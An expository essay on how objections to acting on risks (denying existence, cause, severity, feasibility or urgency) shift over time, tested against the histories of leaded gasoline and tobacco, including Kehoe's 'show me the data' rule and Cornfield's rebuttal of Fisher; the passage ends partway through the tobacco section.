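# Fallback objections in risk debates: leaded gasoline, tobacco, ozone, climate and AI

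## The five objections and the order they are said to follow

A fallback objection is an objection to action that opponents raise, or start to emphasize, after an earlier one has lost force. Campaigners and scientists have complained of such objections in disputes over leaded gasoline, tobacco, the ozone layer and climate change, and people now make the same complaint in arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence. Those who complain often also claim that the objections follow a fixed order: "it isn't happening", "we aren't the cause", "it isn't serious", "nothing can be done" and "there's no hurry".

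The Australian senator Pauline Hanson took the first of those steps. She once maintained that climate change was not happening. By September 2019, according to an article in The Conversation, she seemed willing to accept that the climate was changing but denied that people had contributed to it. Neither position gave any reason to cut emissions.

### Five premises, five objections

The case for acting on a risk depends on five premises: the harm is occurring, a particular product or activity causes it, it is serious, a worthwhile remedy exists, and the remedy shouldn't wait. Each objection in the table denies one of them. The climate examples come from *Sustaining Disbelief*, by the campaign strategist Chris Rose (2007), and *The 5 stages of climate denial are on display*, by Dana Nuccitelli, writing as dana1981 (2013).

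| Objection | What the objector claims | Premise denied | Climate example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence objection | The harm or phenomenon is not occurring | It is happening | Warming stopped 15 years ago |
| Attribution objection | The phenomenon occurs, but the suspected product or activity does not cause it | We cause it | It's a natural cycle |
| Severity objection | The effect is real and has the alleged cause, but it is small, harmless or beneficial | It is serious | Warmer weather would be nice |
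| Feasibility objection | No remedy exists, or the remedy is futile or costs more than the harm | It can be remedied | Renewable energy costs too much and will hurt the poor |
| Urgency objection | Action may be right in time but should wait | It should be done now | There is no need to decide yet |

The argument for action fails if any of its five premises is false, so refuting the attribution objection leaves the other four as open as they were. Suppose somebody gives three of the premises a 90 percent chance of being true, but gives only 20 percent to the claim about cause and 20 percent to the claim about seriousness, each on the assumption that the others hold. She should then put the chance that the argument is sound at about 3 percent (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2). If new evidence about the cause leads her to raise that estimate to 90 percent, the total rises to 13 percent. She will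 now object that the problem isn't serious. To others this looks like a retreat, though she may have believed it all along.

Governments can act without certainty by following a simple rule, which is to act when *p* × *H* × *r* is greater than *C*. Here *p* is the chance that the activity causes the harm, *H* is the size of the harm, *r* is the share of it that the remedy would prevent, and *C* is what the remedy costs. The existence and attribution objections lower *p*, the severity objection lowers *H*, and the feasibility objection lowers *r* or raises *C*. Someone who raises the urgency objection may accept that the inequality holds and still argue for waiting until there is better evidence or a cheaper remedy. Nuccitelli relied on this sort of risk calculation when he called the severity objection a failure of risk management, because a *p* well short of one is enough to justify action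 if the outcome might be catastrophic.

The objections have some logical order. If an existence objection is true, it makes the ones below it in the table unnecessary, because a problem that doesn't exist needs no cure. Each objection further down the table concedes more. An attribution objection accepts that the problem exists, and a severity objection also accepts its cause. But people can raise several objections at once. "It isn't happening, and even if it were, your cure would be worse" is coherent, and lawyers routinely plead in the alternative this way.

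### Schemes that sort and schemes that set an order

Most of the writers cited for the idea of stages didn't propose any. In *States of Denial* (2001), the sociologist Stanley Cohen studied how people and governments respond to news of atrocities and distinguished three kinds of denial by their content. In literal denial, people say that nothing happened. In interpretive denial, they concede the event but give it another name, so that a forced expulsion becomes a "transfer of population". In implicatory denial, they accept both the facts and the usual description and reject only what would follow for them, saying that someone else will deal with it or that an ordinary person can't do anything.

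Literal denial is the existence objection. Interpretive denial covers attribution and severity, and implicatory denial covers feasibility and urgency. Implicatory denial also includes plain indifference, which isn't an objection. Cohen wrote that his chapter "simply classifies" uses of the concept. He also allowed that a denial may be true and made in good faith, which most later versions omit.

People can also begin in the middle of his list. Moon and Treviño-Rangel (2020), in *Involved in something (involucrado en algo)*, interviewed 68 Mexicans about the killings and disappearances of the country's "war on drugs". Sixty-two of them knew, directly or indirectly, someone affected by the violence, so they could hardly resort to literal denial. Instead, they said the victims had been "involved in something" and deserved their fate.

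Cohen did describe retreats from one objection to another. In 1990 he began research with Daphna Golan of the Israeli human rights organization B'Tselem on the torture of Palestinian detainees. Officials and mainstream commentators denied the findings outright, attacked the organization, said that something happened but it wasn't torture, and offered moral justifications. These responses could be a sequence, but they could equally be four replies from different people in the same month, and Cohen gave no dates that would settle it. His account of President Clinton is a clearer example of a retreat. Clinton first denied that anything had happened with Monica Lewinsky, and later argued that what had happened did not count as sexual relations.

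*Die Klimaskeptiker* (2004), by Stefan Rahmstorf, an ocean physicist at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, classifies climate skeptics rather than their denials. An English version, *The climate sceptics*, followed in 2005. Rahmstorf distinguished trend skeptics, who deny that the world is warming, from attribution skeptics, who accept the warming but blame nature, and impact skeptics, who think it harmless or even good. These positions match the existence, attribution and severity objections, but Rahmstorf assigned them to rival camps whose members "quarrel, sometimes ferociously, in internet forums" (quoted in SourceWatch, *Stefan Rahmstorf*). He also described a change over time, calling the trend skeptics "a gradually vanishing breed". This would be a retreat only if they were changing their minds, not if people had simply stopped listening to them.

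In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman named three standard arguments against reform, all of them feasibility objections. The blog post *Reactionary rhetoric* reproduces the passage. The perversity thesis holds that a reform will worsen the condition it is meant to cure, the futility thesis that it will fail to "make a dent", and the jeopardy thesis that it unacceptably endangers some earlier achievement. The historical sequence in Hirschman's book is of the reforms rather than the objections, and follows the successive extensions of civil, political and social rights that the sociologist T. H. Marshall had described.

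An essay in The New York Review of Books applied Hirschman's theses to gun control in the United States, where opponents argued both that legal restrictions would increase violence and that they would have essentially no effect. These predictions contradict each other, but both appeared in the debate at the same time.

Nuccitelli does claim that the objections follow an order. Writing on Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate myths, just before a major report from the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, he listed five stages: deny the problem exists, deny we're the cause, deny it's a problem, deny we can solve it, and say it's too late. He wrote that contrarians who have got through the first two "generally move on" to the next. His list has no urgency objection. "It's too late" is a feasibility objection, since it means that a remedy no longer exists, though one may once have. It is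 close to the opposite of "there's no hurry", although both are arguments for doing nothing today.

His evidence all came from about one week of newspaper articles, which is odd for a claim about change over time. That week, David Rose of the *Mail on Sunday* disputed the loss of Arctic sea ice, the climate scientists John Christy and Roy Spencer disputed the models that tie warming to human activity, and Bjorn Lomborg and Matt Ridley argued that warming was nothing much to worry about. Spencer also complained about the price of wind power. The articles are good evidence that the objections coexist, but they can't show that anyone moves from one to the next.

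Rose's earlier list is a chain of seven questions, each leading to the next only if the answer is yes: could human-made climate change exist, would it matter, can we detect it, are we causing it, should we respond, are the solutions doable, and are they working. He took the order from the IPCC and the governments around it, which dealt with science first and policy afterward. Unlike Nuccitelli, Rose asked whether climate change would matter before he asked whether it had begun. He drew the chain as a line but remarked that he might as well have drawn "a spiral or circle". He worried that because different parts of the public are at different points in the chain, a pollster who lumps them together can report a general "disbelief" that hardly anyone holds.

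The most quoted staged version is a joke from "A Victory for Democracy", an episode of the BBC comedy *Yes, Prime Minister* by Antony Jay and Jonathan Lynn, in which two senior officials recite the standard response to a crisis. They first say that nothing is going to happen, then that something may be about to happen but they should do nothing about it, then that perhaps they should act but there is nothing they can do, and finally that maybe there was something, "but it's too late now". The presenter of The Modern British History Podcast used the lines to introduce *'Yes Minister' crossover with the British Sitcom History Podcast*, and during the Covid-19 pandemic a British blogger posted the scene as *The four stage strategy, applicable to Boris Johnson and coronavirus*.

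The joke works because the officials know all four lines before the crisis begins. They deliver the lines in order, moving to the next because time has passed, not because anyone has refuted the last one.

### The sequence claim and the repertoire view

The sequence claim is that opponents of action move through these objections in a predictable order. The best argument for it is that each objection concedes more than the one before, and opponents prefer to concede as little as they can. They would therefore keep to the existence objection until the evidence made it embarrassing, then move to the attribution objection, and so on. A sensible defender of the claim would accept that people move at different speeds and insist only that they move in the same direction.

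Some actual shifts in argument fit this order. In the 1990s, by Nuccitelli's account, Christy and Spencer built a satellite temperature record that seemed to show no warming of the lower atmosphere, and they and other contrarians declared that there was no problem. The record contained errors that had added a false cooling trend. Once corrected, it showed warming in line with surface measurements, and by 2013 both men were arguing about causes instead.

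The sociologist Jared Del Rosso gave a similar account of the Bush administration and torture in The Conversation's *How to get away with torture, insurrection, you name it* (2022). After the photographs from Abu Ghraib prison came out in 2004, American officials called the abuse deplorable but isolated. Later revelations about Guantánamo Bay and the CIA's secret prisons made that claim untenable, and the defense became that "enhanced interrogation" was acceptable. Del Rosso saw "clear stages of denial" in scandals generally. *The Reality of Torture*, a study of how members of Congress talked about detainees between 2003 and 2008, supports the idea that new evidence prompts such shifts, since changes in their language typically followed the release of official documents. The study also found that control of congressional committees influenced the debate.

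On the repertoire view, opponents of action have all the objections available from the start and change only which ones they emphasize. They lead with whichever suits the audience and the day's news, and if one goes badly they talk more about another without dropping any. (*Reactionary rhetoric reconsidered*, a critique of Hirschman, also uses the term, characterizing reactionary politics by its lasting "rhetorical repertoire".)

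Cohen himself comes close to this. Hamm (2002), reviewing *States of Denial*, drew attention to his principle that literal denial and ideological justification must occur together. The Argentine junta of the late 1970s both denied its secret terror and justified it as the defense of Western and Christian civilization. Spencer, who best illustrates the sequence claim, also provides a milder example of the rival pattern, in which objections occur together. In one sentence of a 2013 editorial, he denied that most of the current change was human-caused (an attribution objection) and that it was "a threat to future generations" (a severity objection). He added the feasibility objection about cost in the same editorial.

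Three observations would help to tell the two apart.

| Observation | Expected on the sequence claim | Expected on the repertoire view |
|---|---|---|
| The date each objection first appears | Staggered, in the order of the list | Close together, near the start of the dispute |
| Whether the same speaker moves | Individuals drop one objection and take up the next | Individuals keep several and vary the stress |
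| Whether abandoned objections return | Seldom | Whenever news or audience favors them |

None of these is easy to establish. An objection may be older than its earliest surviving example, and a company may use an argument in private memoranda or trade journals years before the public hears it. An early appearance may also be a passing "even if" that nobody took up, so a historian needs to know what share of attention each objection received as well as when it first appeared. For climate change, Travis Coan and colleagues have measured such shares using a detailed taxonomy of contrarian claims, and another group has listed twelve delay arguments, which accept the problem but justify little action, later action or action by someone else.

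Counts of texts can't show whether individuals changed position. If trend skeptics retire and impact skeptics take over their newspaper columns, published objections will shift from whether warming exists to how severe it is, even if nobody changes position. The 2019 article that reported Hanson's move also said that efforts to recast climate change as natural had "replaced" outright denial in the wider debate. That could have happened because people changed their minds or because different people took their place, and one senator's case can't show which. Finding out requires following named people and organizations over years.

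Returns to an earlier objection are the most telling observation, because a claimed sequence that allows skipping, overlap and relapse would fit any record. Nuccitelli wrote that most contrarians had come to accept substantial warming, but that many had "regressed" to denying the problem by arguing that warming had stopped 15 years before. Whether this counts as a return to the earlier objection depends partly on how that objection is defined. Someone who says that warming has stopped concedes that there was some, which people who relied on the uncorrected satellite record had not done.

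## Leaded gasoline: from the 1925 conference to the worldwide phase-out

The dispute over leaded gasoline lasted almost a century, and its participants left enough letters, transcripts and court papers to date most of the objections. On December 9, 1921, General Motors researchers in Dayton, Ohio, found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of gasoline stopped engine knock, the badly timed combustion that kept engineers from building more efficient engines. *Ethyl* (Kovarik, 2005) reports that a penny's worth treated a gallon. Thomas Midgley, who ran the research, calculated that the additive could earn about $36 million a year. GM, DuPont (which owned part of GM) and Standard Oil of New Jersey formed the Ethyl Corporation to sell it, and they kept the word "lead" off the label.

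In 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the U.S. Public Health Service that lead dust would hang low over busy streets, and the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, asked GM's chairman whether anyone had considered this. Midgley replied with an existence objection. He admitted that "no actual experimental data has been taken" but was confident that the average street would have too little lead for anyone to detect (Needleman and Gee, *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*). Leaded gasoline went on sale in February 1923.

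In late October 1924, men making the additive at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate and turn violent. Five died within about a week. Counts of the deaths there and at the GM and DuPont plants range from about 11 to 19. A Bayway supervisor said the men "probably went insane because they worked too hard", and Midgley, who poured the additive over his own hands for reporters, blamed workers who ignored instructions. Both men were raising an attribution objection, which accepted that the illness was real but attributed it to the workers' conduct. Midgley kept to the existence objection on the risk to motorists, saying that over 10,000 filling stations and garages had handled the diluted product with no reported ill effects.

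Midgley added a feasibility objection the following April, when he told the American Chemical Society that tetraethyl lead was "the only material available" for preventing engine knock. He already knew of alternatives. In October 1921 he had driven a high-compression car from Dayton to Indianapolis on a blend containing 30 percent alcohol, and in 1922 he had published a paper on the antiknock effects of alcohol and benzene. In September 1925 Frank Howard of Standard Oil wrote privately to GM's research chief, Charles Kettering, that benzene blends were "equal or superior" to leaded gasoline in knock rating. Midgley could have defended a weaker objection about cost and supply, since he had put the cost of alcohol from farm waste at two dollars a gallon and thought that benzene from coal could meet only about a fifth of demand. But in public he and Kettering said that there was no alternative.

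### The conference of May 1925

The companies suspended sales on May 5, 1925, and Cumming held a conference in Washington on May 20. He told the delegates that no federal law would let him stop the sale of the additive even if they found it harmful. The transcript, the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925), records the two sides' argument over the burden of proof.

Howard, speaking for Ethyl, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that would stretch the country's petroleum, and said it would be an "unheard-of blunder" to give it up out of fear. Robert Kehoe, a young Cincinnati physician whom GM had hired the year before, promised that if anyone showed an actual hazard, the companies would stop selling leaded gasoline "from that moment". Until then, he said, nobody should discard such a useful product on the basis of opinions. Howard's argument was a feasibility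 objection. Kehoe's comes closest to an urgency objection, since he accepted that the companies should stop, but only once someone had shown a hazard.

Critics wanted the makers to bear the burden of proof. Joseph Aub of Harvard calculated that if all the country's gasoline contained the additive, cars would scatter 50,000 tons of lead a year, and he said the makers must first prove that this was not poisonous. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted that the poisoning would develop so insidiously that leaded gasoline would be in nearly universal use before the public noticed. He also reminded the companies that they had approached him in March 1922 about an investigation and then dropped the matter.

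Two public health officials proposed that a committee study the hazard and that distribution stop until the committee reported. Francis Patterson, of Pennsylvania's labor department, objected that the committee could hardly learn the effects of a fuel that nobody was using. The final resolution left out the halt, but sales did not resume until June 1926.

The committee had about seven months and studied 252 garage workers, drivers and factory hands. It found some damage to red blood cells but no outward signs of lead poisoning, and in January 1926 it reported "no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded gasoline under proper regulations. It had very little evidence about the risk to the general public. An Ethyl laboratory test had suggested that 70 percent of the lead stayed in the engine, and from such figures one member made a "very tentative" estimate of 0.02 micrograms of lead per cubic meter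 of air. City air in the 1960s held more than 1 microgram per cubic meter, over fifty times as much. The members warned that wider use might create conditions "very different from those studied by us" and asked that the investigation continue. The Public Health Service instead took Kehoe's advice and left further studies to the industry.

### The Kehoe rule

Alan Loeb called the position that came out of the 1925 conference the Kehoe rule. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, and Kovarik also describe it. Over the following decades, Kehoe developed it into a four-step argument.

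1. Lead is natural. It is in soil, plants and water, so everyone has some in the body, whether or not they go near gasoline.
2. The body excretes it. Intake and output come into balance, so a steady exposure does not build up without limit.
3. Harm begins only above a threshold, which Kehoe put at about 80 micrograms per deciliter of blood in adults, and the public is far below it.
4. Anyone who wants to remove lead from gasoline must first prove that it is doing harm.

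The first step is an attribution objection, because the lead in a city dweller's blood may not have come from cars. The second and third together make a severity objection, and the fourth is an urgency objection. Ethyl's executives may have had the severity objection from the beginning. In a 1960 interview, Howard recalled that Midgley had argued "from the outset" that everyone takes in lead and that the question was one of balance, though Howard was recalling events from some 35 years earlier.

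Kehoe had evidence for the first step, some of it carefully gathered. For the 1925 conference he recruited men through an employment agency in Columbus, Ohio, where he said nobody had sold leaded gasoline. One person took their histories, another examined them, and the laboratory tested their urine and feces without knowing whose samples they were. In results from ten men in each group, the unexposed men excreted as much lead as the exposed ones. Aub disputed this at once, because his own laboratory had found no lead in the stools of normal people. A Yale colleague of Henderson's accepted the finding but drew the opposite conclusion, that if everyone excreted lead, everyone must be taking it in from somewhere.

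Kehoe was right that lead was nearly everywhere, but he wrongly assumed that this made it natural and therefore harmless. When critics said that his control groups were contaminated, he went to a farming village outside Mexico City and found lead there too. Needleman (1998) points out in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* that Kehoe also found lead in the villagers' dishes, which had a lead glaze, and dismissed this.

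The fourth step was not a fair test, because few independent scientists were looking for harm. GM, DuPont and Ethyl gave $130,000 to start the laboratory that Kehoe directed in Cincinnati, and he was also Ethyl's medical director. For about forty years the industry provided nearly all the money for lead research. Kehoe described his laboratory as "the only source of new information" on standards for lead exposure.

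To show harm, critics would have needed to compare people who had taken in lead with people who had not, and after a few years of leaded exhaust hardly anyone was unexposed. They would also have needed a way to detect mild harm, but Kehoe defined lead poisoning by its clinical symptoms. In 1943 the physician Randolph Byers reported behavior problems in 20 children who had had lead poisoning. According to Kovarik, lead industry officials offered Byers research money and threatened to sue when he refused it.

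Any study leaves some uncertainty, so the industry could always ask for another, as the tobacco companies did. Loeb argued that Ethyl came out well either way. If leaded gasoline was harmless, the company had been right to sell it, and if it was harmful, the proof would take decades and the public would bear the damage in the meantime. The earlier test was to act when *p* × *H* × *r* exceeds *C*. Under Kehoe's rule, *p* counts as zero until it is close to one, so the size of the harm never affects the decision.

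### Patterson's distinction

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, had measured the age of the Earth from the lead that uranium leaves behind as it decays. To do this, he had to build a laboratory with filtered air and purified reagents, because outside lead kept contaminating his samples. He concluded that this contamination was worth studying in itself, and that other laboratories had missed it because their own air and instruments were contaminated.

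In his 1965 article *Contaminated and Natural Lead Environments of Man*, Clair Patterson argued that scientists who spoke of "normal" lead levels had confused typical levels, which were common among people alive at the time, with natural levels, which existed before people began mining and burning lead. He estimated that the typical American carried at least 100 times the natural amount.

How contaminated city air seemed depended on the baseline. It held roughly 1 microgram of lead per cubic meter, about a hundredth of the 100 micrograms Kehoe considered safe. Patterson put the natural level at 0.0005 micrograms, so by his estimate city air held about 2,000 times as much lead as it once had.

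All of Kehoe's steps depended on the first one. If his control groups were contaminated, they could not show that lead was natural or harmless. The balance between their intake and output showed only that the body can reach a steady state at a polluted level. Kehoe replied that people had adapted to lead, but Patterson answered that a few thousand years of exposure was far too short for that. Patterson had not shown that typical levels made anyone ill. He inferred that they did from the size of the increase, and he wrote that effects below the accepted threshold might be difficult or impossible to detect.

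Kehoe reviewed the manuscript for the journal and recommended publication so that others could see how wrong it was, calling Patterson "woefully ignorant" of the field. The two men testified a week apart in June 1966 before a Senate subcommittee under Edmund Muskie. Kehoe said there was "not the slightest" evidence that people were taking in more lead from the air than in 1937. Muskie asked Patterson whether it was logical to classify levels as natural, typical and contaminated. Patterson answered, "Not if your purpose is to sell lead." By then he had lost his contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute, and trustees of his institute had tried to have him dismissed, according to a letter he wrote later.

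### Regulation before proof

GM sold its share of Ethyl in 1962 and in 1970 announced that it would fit its cars with catalytic converters to meet the new Clean Air Act. Lead ruins the platinum in a converter, so GM, which had introduced leaded gasoline, now needed unleaded fuel. Medical officers at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also wanted a health-based limit, in case somebody invented a converter that tolerated lead.

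On November 28, 1973, the EPA ordered refiners to cut the lead in all gasoline in steps, from an average of about 2.2 grams a gallon to 0.5 grams within five years. Oil prices were soaring, and on December 2 a full-page advertisement in The New York Times showed a barrel pouring oil down a manhole, with the headline claim that taking lead out of gasoline would amount to dumping a million barrels of oil a day. The EPA estimated the loss at 30,000 barrels a day.

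Ethyl, DuPont and other companies sued. They argued that removing lead would cost enormous sums and waste crude oil, that lead in the air had poisoned nobody, and that any effects at low doses were not harmful. Their lawsuit combined the feasibility, existence and severity objections. In December 1974 a three-judge panel set the regulations aside. According to a 1975 article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1975), the panel faulted the EPA for lacking definite proof that lead had made a substantial part of the population ill.

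In March 1976 the full D.C. Circuit reversed the panel by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency*. Congress had let the EPA control fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. The companies said that this required proof of actual harm, and proof that lead from gasoline was dangerous "in and of itself". Judge Skelly Wright, for the majority, held that to endanger means to threaten harm, so the agency needed to show only a significant risk. He also held that the agency could count lead from gasoline together with lead from food and paint. If airborne lead and diet each added 30 micrograms to a person's blood level, neither would be a definite threat alone, but the total of 60 would be.

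The majority rejected Kehoe's fourth step. They wrote that when a statute is precautionary and the science unsettled, "we will not demand rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect" (quoted in Environmental Law Reporter, 2011). The judges did not find that lead in gasoline was harming people. Wright called the evidence "inconclusive but suggestive" and wrote that the court might equally have upheld a decision not to regulate.

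### The blood surveys

The fall in leaded gasoline sales then provided the kind of evidence the industry had been asking for. Between February 1976 and February 1980, a federal health survey covered 27,801 Americans chosen to represent the whole population, and government laboratories measured the lead in the blood of 9,933 of them. Over those four years, the lead used in gasoline fell by about 50 percent, and average blood lead fell almost in step with it, by about 37 percent, or 5.4 micrograms per deciliter.

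Joseph Annest of the National Center for Health Statistics and his colleagues, who published the analysis in 1983, tested other explanations for the decline, which remained after they allowed for age, sex, race, income, region, season and whether people lived in cities. The laboratories had also measured blind control samples throughout, and LEAD Action News, a campaign group's newsletter, reported that these showed no trend, which ruled out a drift in the instruments. Changes in paint or diet were unlikely to account for so large a fall. The American survey also had a representative sample and proper control of confounding factors, both of which *Lead in petrol and levels of lead in blood* found lacking in most published studies of the question.

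An experiment in Italy supported the same conclusion by a different method. For a time, gasoline sold around Turin contained lead from Australia's Broken Hill mines, which has a distinctive mix of isotopes. After that supply ended in 1979, the Australian signature in residents' blood fell by 30 percent, which suggested that gasoline had supplied about that share of their lead.

The two results give different estimates of how much blood lead came from gasoline. If halving the lead in gasoline cut American blood lead by 37 percent, and nothing else changed, then gasoline was the source of nearly three-quarters of Americans' blood lead. That estimate is too high if other sources also declined, as some may have, while the Turin estimate would be too low because its method would miss older gasoline lead already in soil and food. On either figure, it was no longer reasonable to claim that cars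 made no real difference to the lead in people's blood.

Establishing how severe the harm was required other evidence. In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman, who later wrote about Kehoe and Patterson, published a study of lead in the baby teeth of more than 2,000 children. Children with more lead in their teeth had lower IQs, by about 5 points on average. The industry called this difference small. But with an average IQ of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, a 5-point drop in the average raises the share of children scoring below 70 from 2.3 to 4.8 percent and cuts the share above 130 from 2.3 to 1.0 percent.

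### Costs, a reversal and the last country

The Reagan administration came close to undoing the phase-down. A task force under Vice President George H. W. Bush put the lead limits on a list of rules to reconsider, and in February 1982 the EPA proposed relaxing them. In a remark published that year, Lawrence Blanchard of Ethyl's board complained that bringing up the horrors of lead poisoning was like discussing chlorine gas attacks at a hearing on purifying water. This is a severity objection. The analogy works if the doses in question are harmless, but that was the point in dispute. By then the EPA had the results of the blood survey, and in October 1982 it tightened the limits instead. It cut them to 0.5 grams per gallon in July 1985 and 0.1 grams in January 1986.

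The million-barrel forecast looks very poor. By 1986 refiners had removed more than 98 percent of the lead that American gasoline contained in 1970, and they already had to make unleaded fuel for cars with converters. In 1996 the World Bank estimated that the health care savings from removing lead were more than ten times the cost of switching. It described the alternatives as commercially available and well understood. Oil companies in West Germany had similarly warned that the country's strict lead limit of January 1976 would wear out engines. Once the limit was in force, they assured motorists just as fervently that the new fuel would do no harm.

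Other countries took longer. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars, stopped in July 2021, 99 years after Clark's warning. Small piston-engine planes still use leaded fuel.

### Did the objections come in order?

Writing about lead gunshot for the Oxford Lead Symposium, David Stroud compiled a table of six recurring arguments from the gasoline debates. The first is denial, and the last is the claim, made once change is inevitable, that there was never much of a problem. His wording implies an order, but the dates of his examples do not follow it.

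| Argument in the table | Closest kind of objection | Dates of the examples |
|---|---|---|
| There is no issue to address | Existence, mostly | 1954, 1981, 1986, 1995 |
| The science shows no problem | Existence | 1966, 1975 |
| Research from other countries doesn't apply here | Attribution | 1987 |
| The effects are measurable but do no damage | Severity | 1982 |
| There is no alternative, or change costs too much | Feasibility | 1971 |
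| It was easy, and there was never a problem | None, since the change has happened | 1976 |

This is weak evidence by itself, because Stroud chose the quotations to illustrate themes and they come from several countries that removed lead at different times. A defender of the sequence claim could say that New Zealand in 1986 was at an earlier stage than Germany in 1976.

The American record is harder to explain that way. By May 1925, Midgley, Howard and Kehoe had between them denied any danger to the public, blamed the workers for the deaths, said there was no alternative and asked everyone to wait for proof. Kehoe had also told the conference that the amounts of lead he found in people were of no particular importance. Within about three years of the first warning, the same few people were using almost all of the objections. In 1973 Ethyl and DuPont again raised several objections together.

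The companies did make some concessions. In 1966 Kehoe had insisted that people were absorbing no more lead from the air than before the war. By the 1976 ruling, Nalco, DuPont and PPG, three of the companies that had sued, accepted that lead in the air contributes to lead in the blood, but disputed how much and whether it mattered. This shift from attribution toward severity is in the direction that the sequence claim predicts.

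Objections shifted less in Britain. The Labour MP Joyce Butler told the House of Commons in 1978 that the arguments over lead had "subtly changed over the years", but she meant that the public had come to share her fears (Hansard, 1978). In 1983 the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, which advised the government, recommended phasing out leaded gasoline. In March 1984 an environment minister, William Waldegrave, reported that Associated Octel, which made the additive in Britain, had been sending him letters "rehearsing its arguments" (Hansard, 1984). In 1995, thirty years after Patterson's article, Octel was still describing lead as "a naturally occurring toxin, as are alcohol, sugar and salt".

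## Tobacco: disputing the cause

By 1953 the American cigarette companies were in a worse position than Ethyl in 1925, because scientists had already published evidence against their product. Surveys of patients had linked smoking to lung cancer, and researchers had raised tumors on mice by painting their skin with cigarette tar. In mid-December the heads of nearly all the major companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. According to PBS's *A Council of War*, they worked with the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton to form the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which would insist that there was no proof that smoking causes disease. They also agreed not to compete over health by advertising any brand as less likely to cause "you-know-what", in the words of a planning memorandum quoted in the D.C. Circuit's *USA v. Council for Tobacco Research, et al* (2009).

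### The Frank Statement

On January 4, 1954, the companies ran a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers. The text, reprinted in the archive document *Jan. 4, 1954*, credited four points to unnamed "distinguished authorities":

1. Medical research indicates many possible causes of lung cancer.
2. The authorities do not agree on what the cause is.
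3. There is no proof that smoking is one of the causes.
4. The statistics linking smoking to the disease could apply equally well to many other aspects of modern life, and numerous scientists question whether they are valid at all.

The companies added that they believed their products were "not injurious to health", and they promised to pay for research.

The first three points are attribution objections. Nobody could sensibly deny that people were dying of lung cancer. The fourth combines two objections, that the statistics may be wrong and that even if they are right, they don't single out smoking. The promise of research is close to an urgency objection because it gave smokers a reason to wait. So this dispute began with the second objection on the list, and the companies kept to what the D.C. Circuit called their "open question" position for more than forty years.

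In 1954 that position was arguable, since some eminent scientists doubted the evidence. It became harder to hold honestly as the companies did more research of their own. Gladys Kessler, the federal judge who later heard the government's fraud case against them, found that they knew of a scientific consensus on lung cancer by January 1964. She summarized her findings in a 2012 opinion, *USA v. Philip Morris USA, et al.* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia).

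### Fisher's hidden trait

Researchers could not randomly assign people to smoke for decades, so they compared people who had chosen to smoke with people who hadn't, and the two groups might differ in other ways. R. A. Fisher, a geneticist and one of the founders of modern statistics, raised this objection in 1957 and 1958. He suggested that some inherited trait makes people both more inclined to smoke and more prone to lung cancer. If so, smokers would get more lung cancer even if cigarettes were harmless, in which case quitting would not protect them. He cited data showing that identical twins resembled each other in their smoking habits more than fraternal twins did. This was some evidence that genes affect smoking, but it did not show that the same genes affect cancer.

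The statistician Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues replied in 1959 with *Smoking and lung cancer*. They accepted that such a trait might exist and worked out in a few lines how common it would have to be.

Suppose that smoking does nothing and that lung cancer depends only on the hidden trait. Let *a* be the share of smokers who have the trait and *b* the smaller share of nonsmokers who have it. Let *u* be the risk of lung cancer for people with the trait, and *v* the lower risk for people without it. Then:

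- smokers' risk = *a* × *u* + (1 − *a*) × *v*
- nonsmokers' risk = *b* × *u* + (1 − *b*) × *v*

Multiplying the nonsmokers' risk by *a*/*b* turns its first term into *a* × *u*, the same as the smokers' first term. Its second term becomes (*a*/*b* − *a*) × *v*, which is at least as large as the smokers' second term because *a*/*b* is greater than one. The product is therefore at least as large as the smokers' risk. So if smokers have nine times the risk of nonsmokers, the trait must be at least nine times as common among smokers.

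For example, if 10 percent of nonsmokers have the trait, at least 90 percent of smokers must have it. Suppose that people with the trait die of lung cancer at a rate of 100 per 100,000 a year, and that people without it never get the disease. With the trait in 90 percent of smokers, the rates are 90 for smokers and 10 for nonsmokers, a ratio of nine to one. If people without the trait have a small risk, say 5 per 100,000, the rates become 90.5 and 14.5 and the ratio falls to about six, so a ninefold difference in how common the trait is would not be enough. A trait that more than one in nine nonsmokers have could never explain a ninefold ratio, because more than 100 percent of smokers would need to have it.

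The second condition concerns the trait's effect on cancer. Smokers' risk cannot be higher than *u*, and nonsmokers' risk cannot be lower than *v*, so *u* must be at least nine times *v*. *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios* (Leppälä, 2023) gives both conditions as the standard modern form of the result. A trait that only just met both would still not explain the whole ratio. Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding worked out how strong the trait's links to smoking and cancer must be together. If the links are equally strong, each must be at least *R* + √(*R* × (*R* − 1)), where *R* is the observed risk ratio. For a ratio of nine, that is about 17.5.

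Cornfield and his colleagues argued that a trait linked to smoking that strongly should have been noticeable, and that nobody had found or even suggested one. This did not prove that no such trait exists, but anyone who still believed in one had to assume that its link to smoking was extremely strong and had gone unnoticed.

Geneticists have since found a shared genetic cause of the kind Fisher had in mind. Variants on chromosome 15 affect how people smoke and directly raise the risk of lung cancer. *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (2026) cites an estimate that, at a fixed level of smoking, the odds of lung cancer are 1.7 times as high for people with two copies of the variant as for people with none. By the second condition, this effect is far too weak to explain the link between smoking and lung cancer. Even if every smoker had two copies and no nonsmoker had any,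 the variant would give smokers only about 1.7 times the risk of nonsmokers.

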